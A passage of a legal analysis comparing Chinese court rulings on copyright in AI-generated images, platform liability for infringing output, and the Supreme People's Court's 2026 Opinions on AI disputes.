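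*China GenAI Litigation Update* (Ran, Huang and colleagues, 2026) quotes the passage, which is much narrower. SCLA had asked the court to make Shuimu delete all Ultraman material, including what users had stored. The judges refused because users might "study, research, appreciate, or otherwise make fair use" of their pictures without publishing them. Those users, not Shuimu, had trained the Ultraman LoRAs, and no evidence showed that Shuimu had trained a base model on the character.

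The judges did comment on training in general. According to CMS, they favoured a lenient standard for data input and training and a stricter one for output and its use, because AI development needs large amounts of data. Hogan Lovells reports that they thought training could in theory be fair use if there was no evidence that the technology used a work's original elements, interfered with its normal use or unreasonably harmed the owner. These comments suggest how the court might approach a claim against a developer, but they do not make commercial training lawful, and the court still ordered Shuimu to delete the published Ultraman LoRAs.

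Other lawyers are more cautious. Ye, Zhao and Lu (2026), in *AI 纠纷解决（二）*, warn that courts may well find that unlicensed training infringes the reproduction right, because developers load and store works on servers. Ran and colleagues describe two opposing arguments. Some Chinese scholars say training uses works only as statistical samples, so it does not exploit their expression. Others say a copy held briefly in a computer's memory falls outside the reproduction right, though this would not excuse a developer who keeps a permanent dataset.

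### Different facts or different law?

| | Guangzhou | Hangzhou |
|---|---|---|
| Source of Ultraman's appearance | Another company's model | LoRAs trained on users' uploads |
| Rights infringed | Reproduction and adaptation | Online dissemination |
| Platform's liability | Direct | Contributory |
| Fault required for | Damages only | Any liability |
| Award | 10,000 yuan | 30,000 yuan |

The facts explain much of the difference. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Property 2026*, attribute the Guangzhou result to Tab's system having generated the infringing pictures itself in response to users' input. The Beijing court's reasoning in *Li v. Liu* fits this explanation. A user who types only "Ultraman" chooses almost nothing about the picture, so its expression must come from the service. In the Hangzhou case, users had collected pictures of the character and trained a model to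 reproduce it.

The legal claims also differed. SCLA's copyright claim in Hangzhou was about online dissemination, so the judges asked who had made the pictures available to the public and did not have to decide who makes a copy when a platform's computers generate it. The Hangzhou users had infringed by publishing the pictures. Chinese law permits some personal use, so a Tab user who made an Ultraman picture for private enjoyment might not have infringed. In that case, Tab's operator could not have contributed to an infringement by that user.

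But the courts' reasoning also conflicts. The Hangzhou judges stressed that users gave the commands and that providers cannot fully control the output. Tab's users also gave commands, and its operator had less control over the model than Shuimu had over its own. Conversely, if generating a similar picture is enough for direct infringement, Shuimu's platform infringed directly every time someone used an Ultraman LoRA.

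Suppose someone had typed "Ultraman" on Shuimu's platform without a LoRA and received a recognisable picture. Under the Guangzhou approach, Shuimu would have infringed as soon as the picture appeared. A court following the Hangzhou reasoning would probably ask first whether Shuimu should have foreseen it. The two courts therefore seem to disagree about the legal test, though each result suits its facts. Ma and colleagues find a consensus among Chinese courts that AI platforms do not infringe directly when users supply both the data and the prompts. Tab's users supplied only prompts, so the Guangzhou ruling is consistent with this consensus, but it shows that the consensus does not cover every platform.

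### Objections to direct liability

The Guangzhou ruling's main weakness is that it does not explain why the operator, rather than the user or the model's supplier, made the copies. Ran and colleagues observe that the judges found infringement without considering the operator's control, its knowledge or the user's role. Article 22 of the Interim Measures cannot provide the missing explanation, because it concerns only regulatory duties.

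Xiong would instead apply the rules for storage services by analogy. If a particular prompt reliably reproduced infringing content, the platform might have to change the relevant model parameters. This is closer to the Hangzhou approach and gives a provider a defence when it could not reasonably have prevented the output.

Wu Nan defends direct liability on the grounds that the operator chose the model, offered it to the public, charged for access, and could influence the output, as its filter showed. Wu Nan compares this reasoning with a Japanese doctrine from a 1988 case about karaoke in a bar, under which a business can count as the infringer if it manages and profits from its customers' conduct. Wu Nan also argues that copyright owners need someone to sue, since they cannot sue software and may be unable to identify the model's developer.

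Wu Nan overestimates the last argument, because SCLA was also able to sue the platform in Hangzhou, where the court found only contributory liability. The karaoke comparison is stronger because it gives a reason to attribute the copy to the operator, which the Guangzhou judges should have done. Direct liability is defensible on Tab's facts because the user supplied only a name and the operator sold a service that filled in the rest.

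### The limits of keyword blocking

The "Tiga" prompt showed that keyword blocking is weak because a filter must anticipate every name and description that could produce the character. A broad filter, however, also blocks images that don't infringe. Ghosh asks how much filtering a court can demand and what should trigger a duty to filter, and notes that American courts have faced similar problems with services such as YouTube.

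The Guangzhou order partly avoids the second objection because it lets users keep their prompts and prohibits only similar results. That makes the first problem harder, because the operator must control the pictures as well as the words. It could check each picture before displaying it or ask its supplier to change the model, but it could not retrain someone else's model. The judges said that providers need take only "reasonable, affordable precautions". An operator can use this statement to argue against damages, but it leaves unclear whether an occasional failure would breach the order.

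At least part of the Hangzhou order is easier to carry out than the Guangzhou one, because Shuimu could find and delete the published Ultraman LoRAs, while Tab's operator had no such file. Without those LoRAs, Shuimu's users could no longer generate the character as reliably.

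## 2025–2026: stricter proof of authorship, a change of courts and national guidance

In 2025 and 2026 other Chinese courts ruled on authorship and platform liability. Their rulings depended largely on evidence of how a user had made a picture and what a platform had done about infringement. The internet courts lost jurisdiction over most new copyright cases in November 2025, and ten months later the Supreme People's Court issued its first guidance on AI disputes.

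### The cat pendant

On 16 September 2025 the Beijing Internet Court announced that a content creator named Zhou had lost a copyright claim over an AI-generated picture, "Cat Crystal Diamond Pendant". China IP Law Update's *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort to Claim Copyright Protection* reports that Zhou had posted the picture in a WeChat group during a business partnership with a Beijing technology company. Zhou found the company using it for promotion in October 2023 and March 2024, and sued for infringement of the rights of attribution and online dissemination. The company replied that both sides had chosen the material and prompts, and that Zhou could not prove how the picture was made.

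Zhou had no records from the original session. During the lawsuit, Zhou used the same software to generate descriptive words for the picture. The judges rejected this "after-the-fact simulation" because it described the finished picture and did not reproduce the original prompts. Anyone with a copy of the picture, including the company, could have done the same. Zhou lost again on appeal.

Under the ruling, a person who claims copyright in AI output must explain three things and submit evidence of them:

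- the creative idea
- the content of the prompts
- how they selected and modified the output

Judge Wang Yanjie, commenting on the case, suggested using prompts, successive versions, sketches, and records of selection and editing as evidence. Wang said that, as usual, whoever makes a claim must prove it. But generating a picture takes much less intellectual effort than painting one, so judges need to look more closely at what each user did. Wang advised creators to keep detailed records as they work.

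Some courts also consider whether the user can reproduce the picture. According to Li, Wang and colleagues, failing to get the same output from the same prompts weakens a claim. Ran and colleagues point out that identical prompts and settings may give a different picture each time, partly because the model can change, so reproducibility is a poor test for online services. Li Yunkai could repeat his steps in *Li v. Liu* because he had the model files, the settings and the seed. For most users of an online service, a saved log is better evidence than a repeat attempt.

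### An edited picture and six sets of prompts

In *Lin Chen v. Hangzhou Gaosi Airdome*, case (2024) Su 0581 Min Chu No. 6697, a court in Changshu, Jiangsu province, protected an AI-assisted picture. Lin Chen, a designer, generated it with the online image service Midjourney, then reworked it over several rounds in photo-editing software. Two companies used the picture in online promotion, and Lin sued both. Ran and colleagues quote the judges as finding "personalized modifications and choices" in how Lin refined the prompts and developed the picture. Lin's claim was stronger than Li Yunkai's in one respect, because Lin had also edited the picture directly. Scholars who reject authorship through prompts alone can accept copyright in that kind of editing.

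In November 2025, the Huangpu District court in Shanghai refused to protect six sets of English prompts that the plaintiff had written for Midjourney in 2022, in case (2025) Hu 0101 Min Chu No. 14775. China IP Law Update reports that the prompts were for images of jellyfish, butterflies, gem trees, mushrooms and koi in the style of the Art Nouveau artist Alphonse Mucha. According to Li, Wang and colleagues, the judges regarded unstructured, list-like prompts as ideas, not original expression.

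The cat pendant and Changshu rulings apply *Li v. Liu* more than they narrow it. The Beijing judges had already required personal expression in that case, and Li had documented his process. The Beijing Internet Court also placed *Li v. Liu* first in a list of typical AI cases on 10 September 2025, six days before it announced the cat pendant ruling. According to its summary, the judges could treat the portrait as Li's independent work because there was no evidence to the contrary. In the cat pendant case, the company disputed whether the picture was independent work. Still, a user who kept no records may now lose a copyright claim even over a picture that took a lot of work.

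The Huangpu ruling could narrow *Li v. Liu* if other courts extended its reasoning. The two results are consistent, because a picture can be a work even if its prompt is not. But the Beijing judges found part of Li's personal expression in his choice and order of prompt words, and his prompts were also mostly lists. If a list contains only ideas, the user's expression has to come from something else, such as revisions or editing.

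According to the law firm Merits & Tree's June 2026 AI newsletter, the Guangzhou Internet Court has since also rejected a claim over an AI illustration, ruling that it was not a work because the evidence of its creation was insufficient.

### Medusa: the user pays

On 3 November 2025 the Jinshan District court in Shanghai held a user liable for a LoRA of Medusa, a character from the Chinese animated series *Battle Through the Heavens*, and cleared the platform that hosted the LoRA. The judgment was not public when Li, Wang and colleagues summarised it. ChatGPT-5.1 wrote the fuller account in Pascal's Chatbot Q&As' *Jinshan District People's Court judgment on the Battle Through the Heavens* from other reports, so its details may be unreliable.

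According to that account, the user took more than 20 pictures of Medusa from the series, used the platform's own tool to train a LoRA on them, and published the LoRA, which let other users generate the character. The judges held that the user had infringed the reproduction right and the right of online dissemination by extracting the pictures, training the LoRA and publishing the results. They ordered the user to pay 50,000 yuan, including 20,000 for expenses.

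The facts resemble those of the Hangzhou Ultraman case, but the platforms behaved differently. Li, Wang and colleagues report that the Jinshan platform had a complaints mechanism and intellectual property clauses in its user agreement. According to Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, it also reviewed content. After the complaint, the platform promptly removed all the Medusa LoRAs, updated its keyword filters and alerted AI platforms abroad. Shuimu, the Hangzhou defendant, had declined to review uploads and shown Ultraman content on its homepage.

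These differences do not fully explain the results. Shuimu also took measures once it was sued, but the Hangzhou trial judges held this against it. The Jinshan judges counted a similar response in the platform's favour, although the plaintiff said the platform's "Anime Zone" contained many infringing LoRAs. The character's name may also have mattered. The name "Ultraman" makes it fairly obvious what a LoRA copies, while "Medusa" could refer to the figure from Greek myth. The Jinshan judges discussed the name only when they rejected a separate unfair competition claim.

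The Jinshan court also disagreed with the Guangzhou court, which had found that some of the Ultraman pictures infringed the adaptation right. It held that the Medusa pictures were not works, since nobody had proved substantial human input, and that there could be no adaptation without a new work. On that view, a copyright owner should rely on the reproduction and dissemination rights when a picture comes straight from a model.

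### The training cases still pending

The Medusa ruling covers training by a user who copied a single character and published the result. It does not settle whether a developer may train a general model on millions of works.

Illustrators raised that question at the Beijing Internet Court in a suit over Trik, an AI image tool. Chambers' *Trade Marks & Copyright 2025* (2025) describes a pending case there, evidently the Trik suit, as China's first on whether training infringes copyright. No judgment appears to have been published by December 2026. In January 2025 the video platform iQIYI brought a similar claim against the AI company MiniMax in Shanghai's Xuhui District, over both training and output. It sought about 100,000 yuan, according to Ran and colleagues, who listed the case as still undecided a year later.

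### The internet courts lose copyright

In October 2025 the Supreme People's Court published new jurisdiction rules for the internet courts, effective 1 November. China IP Law Update's *China's Supreme People's Court Strips Internet Courts of Jurisdiction Over AI Copyright* includes a full translation.

| Removed | Added |
|---|---|
| Copyright in works first published online, and online infringement of copyright | Ownership of online data, and data infringement and contracts |
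| Online loan contracts | Online personal information and privacy |
| Harm from defective products bought online | Virtual property |
| Ordinary online infringement of reputation, other personality rights and property | Online unfair competition |

The rules do not mention AI. They moved online copyright cases in general out of the internet courts, so new AI copyright cases now go to other local courts. Under Article 4, a court keeps the cases it accepted before 1 November 2025, so the Trik suit can stay in Beijing. The Guangzhou illustration ruling may have come from another such case, though the newsletter entry does not give the filing date.

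Article 1 also allows a provincial-level high court to assign other types of online case to an internet court, if the Supreme People's Court approves. That could bring AI copyright disputes back to the internet courts. No such assignment appears to have been announced by December 2026.

The Supreme People's Court said it wanted the internet courts to concentrate on "new, cutting-edge, and complex" online cases and leave general and traditional ones to other courts. China Daily's *New regulation adjusts jurisdiction of internet courts* (2025) gives the same explanation and emphasizes the digital economy. The court did not say why AI copyright should count as traditional. Aaron Wininger, who writes China IP Law Update, suggested that the court "perhaps" thought the law on it was settled. This is unlikely, because in September 2026 the court described opinion on the main questions as deeply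 divided. The large number of routine copyright cases is a more plausible explanation, though also a guess.

Under the new division of cases, claims about the same model could go to different courts. Ye and colleagues warn that large-scale scraping of a platform's content for training can be unfair competition if it substitutes for the platform's service or exploits its data in bad faith. A platform could bring that claim in an internet court, while an illustrator whose pictures were in the scraped data would have to sue for copyright infringement elsewhere. The illustrator might not be able to sue for unfair competition instead, since the Hangzhou appeal judges refused to let the Ultraman licensee present a copyright complaint that way.

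### The 2026 Opinions: fault as the default

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued its Opinions on adjudicating disputes involving artificial intelligence (Fa Fa [2026] No. 10). The 24 articles apply to courts throughout China. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the Opinions are a policy document that guides courts in applying existing law without creating new law. A formal judicial interpretation would have taken longer, according to Supreme People's Court Monitor's *The Evolving Relationship Between the National People's Congress & the Supreme People's Court* (2026). The drafters consulted lower courts, government bodies, industry and scholars, but not the general public.

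Under Article 3, the plaintiff must normally prove that the defendant was at fault, unless a statute provides for strict liability or presumes fault. Judges should consider how autonomous and transparent the system is, its risks, the preventive measures the developer or provider took, what was technically possible, and how far the user could foresee and control the harm.

Article 12 applies this approach to copyright. Judges must weigh the type of service, the industry, the source of the training data, each party's role, the preventive measures and the profits. Judge Li Jian, who heads the court's intellectual property division, said at the press conference that liability should match a party's control and duty of care, China Youth Daily reported. Li also said that nobody escapes liability merely because AI generated the content. A user infringes by generating something substantially similar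 to a work they knew of or should have known of, unless an exception such as fair use applies.

This is closer to the Hangzhou court's fault-based test than to the Guangzhou ruling, but it does not overrule either. The Guangzhou judges required fault for damages and found it, so they could probably make the same award today. It is less clear whether a court may still order a platform to stop without finding fault, because Article 3 refers to liability in general and does not address such orders separately. The factors in Article 12 also do not show who makes the copy when a user types a name and a platform returns a picture.

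### What a developer may have to disclose

A copyright owner who sues a developer or provider must first show that the defendant's AI generated the content and that it is substantially similar to the owner's work. If a developer then denies infringement, it has to support its defence. The wording of Article 12, as Yicai reports it, tells courts to order evidence of:

- the sources of the training data
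- records of the training process
- how the model operates
- the scientific theory behind the defence

Judge Li Jian's reason, as quoted in Beijing Youth Daily, is that the technology is opaque and other people cannot obtain this evidence. Li added that the developer has to supply the scientific theory only where necessary.

Xiao Youdan, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told Yicai that this was the greatest breakthrough in the Opinions. It should help a copyright owner who suspects copying but cannot inspect the model. It would have helped less in the Guangzhou case, where the defendant ran a website on another company's model and presumably had no training records. In such a case, the owner may also need to sue the model's developer.

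### Notices and personality rights

Article 7 sets rules for notices to generative AI providers in two situations. Only one of the rules is expressly limited to personality rights, such as the rights to reputation and privacy.

When a model generates infringing content on its own, such as a false accusation, the provider is liable if it receives notice and does not promptly take measures such as stopping the output. The notice must contain initial evidence and the complainant's real identity. The Supreme People's Court confined this rule to personality rights, so a copyright owner cannot rely on it directly.

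When a user deliberately induces infringing content with prompts, the user is liable. Once notified, the provider must also act promptly, for instance by blocking the prompts. The rule refers to "infringing content" that harms others, which could cover copyright infringement. But CCTV and China Youth Daily both presented it as a rule about personality rights, and it appears in the part of the Opinions on general infringement, separate from the articles on intellectual property. It is therefore arguable whether the rule applies in copyright cases. Copyright owners can still rely on Article 12 and the older rules on online services.

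Zhou Jiahai, director of the Supreme People's Court's research office, told CCTV that providers cannot be expected to predict, review and block every infringing output in advance. The Hangzhou judges had said much the same about copyright.

### Two questions left open

The Supreme People's Court did not decide whether AI output can be a copyright work or whether developers may train models on copyrighted works without permission. Judge Li Jian said opinions on both questions had differed widely during drafting. The drafters explained the disagreement in a commentary, which Yicai summarised.

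The drafters said that scholars and judges disagree about whether AI output can meet the legal requirements for a work, and that no country had yet legislated on the matter. The second claim is doubtful, since British law has had a rule on the authorship of computer-generated works since 1988, as Ran and colleagues note. The Opinions do settle the equivalent question for patents, by treating a person who uses AI as the inventor if they made a creative contribution to the invention's substantive features.

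One side compared training with human learning. It argued that training usually does not reproduce the works or interfere with their normal use, and that developers could not realistically get permission from so many scattered owners. The other side replied that models sometimes do reproduce works or produce competing content, that commercial and non-commercial training may need different treatment, and that the current fair use rules do not cover training. The last objection is the strongest, because it would still apply if a court found a particular model harmless. The Supreme People's Court was more definite about personal information. Under Article 6, training on lawfully public personal information is generally allowed within a reasonable scope, unless the person has expressly refused or the effect on their rights is serious.

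A separate amendment to the Supreme People's Court's copyright interpretation took effect on 1 September 2026. Lexis China's *SPC Amends Judicial Interpretation on Copyright Civil Disputes* reports that the amendment refined the rules on fair use. On 7 September, however, the court still described training as unresolved. MLex's *China courts clarify unfair-competition risks for AI, digital conduct* reports that on 9 September the court released nine typical cases on unfair competition, some involving AI-generated content. No copyright judgment applying Article 12 appears to have been published by early December.

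### Reading the rulings as a group

Ran and colleagues, of the law firm Covington & Burling, see a "middle ground" on authorship. In their reading, China requires personal expression from the user but, unlike American practice, does not require complete control over the output. This describes *Li v. Liu* and the Changshu ruling well. However, their summary table too firmly presents user copyright as China's position, since the country's highest court has declined to adopt one. They also distinguish Guangzhou's strict approach to platforms from Hangzhou's fault-based one, which the Medusa ruling and the Opinions both favour.

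Li, Wang and colleagues describe a shift from accepting basic human choices to demanding rigorous records. The later cases support their claim about proof, but their account understates how strict the early standard was. Hugh Stephens Blog's *Copyright Litigation in China* also understates it by calling the Chinese approach to human involvement "relatively loose". The plaintiff Li needed only modest creative input for copyright in his portrait, but he documented that input better than Zhou did.

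Li, Wang and colleagues also say Chinese courts have set out the principle that training may be fair use if it is transformative, uses a reasonable amount and does not damage the market for the original works. The rulings do not support this as a general principle, because the Hangzhou judges' comments on training did not decide their case and the Jinshan judges held a user liable for training on Medusa.
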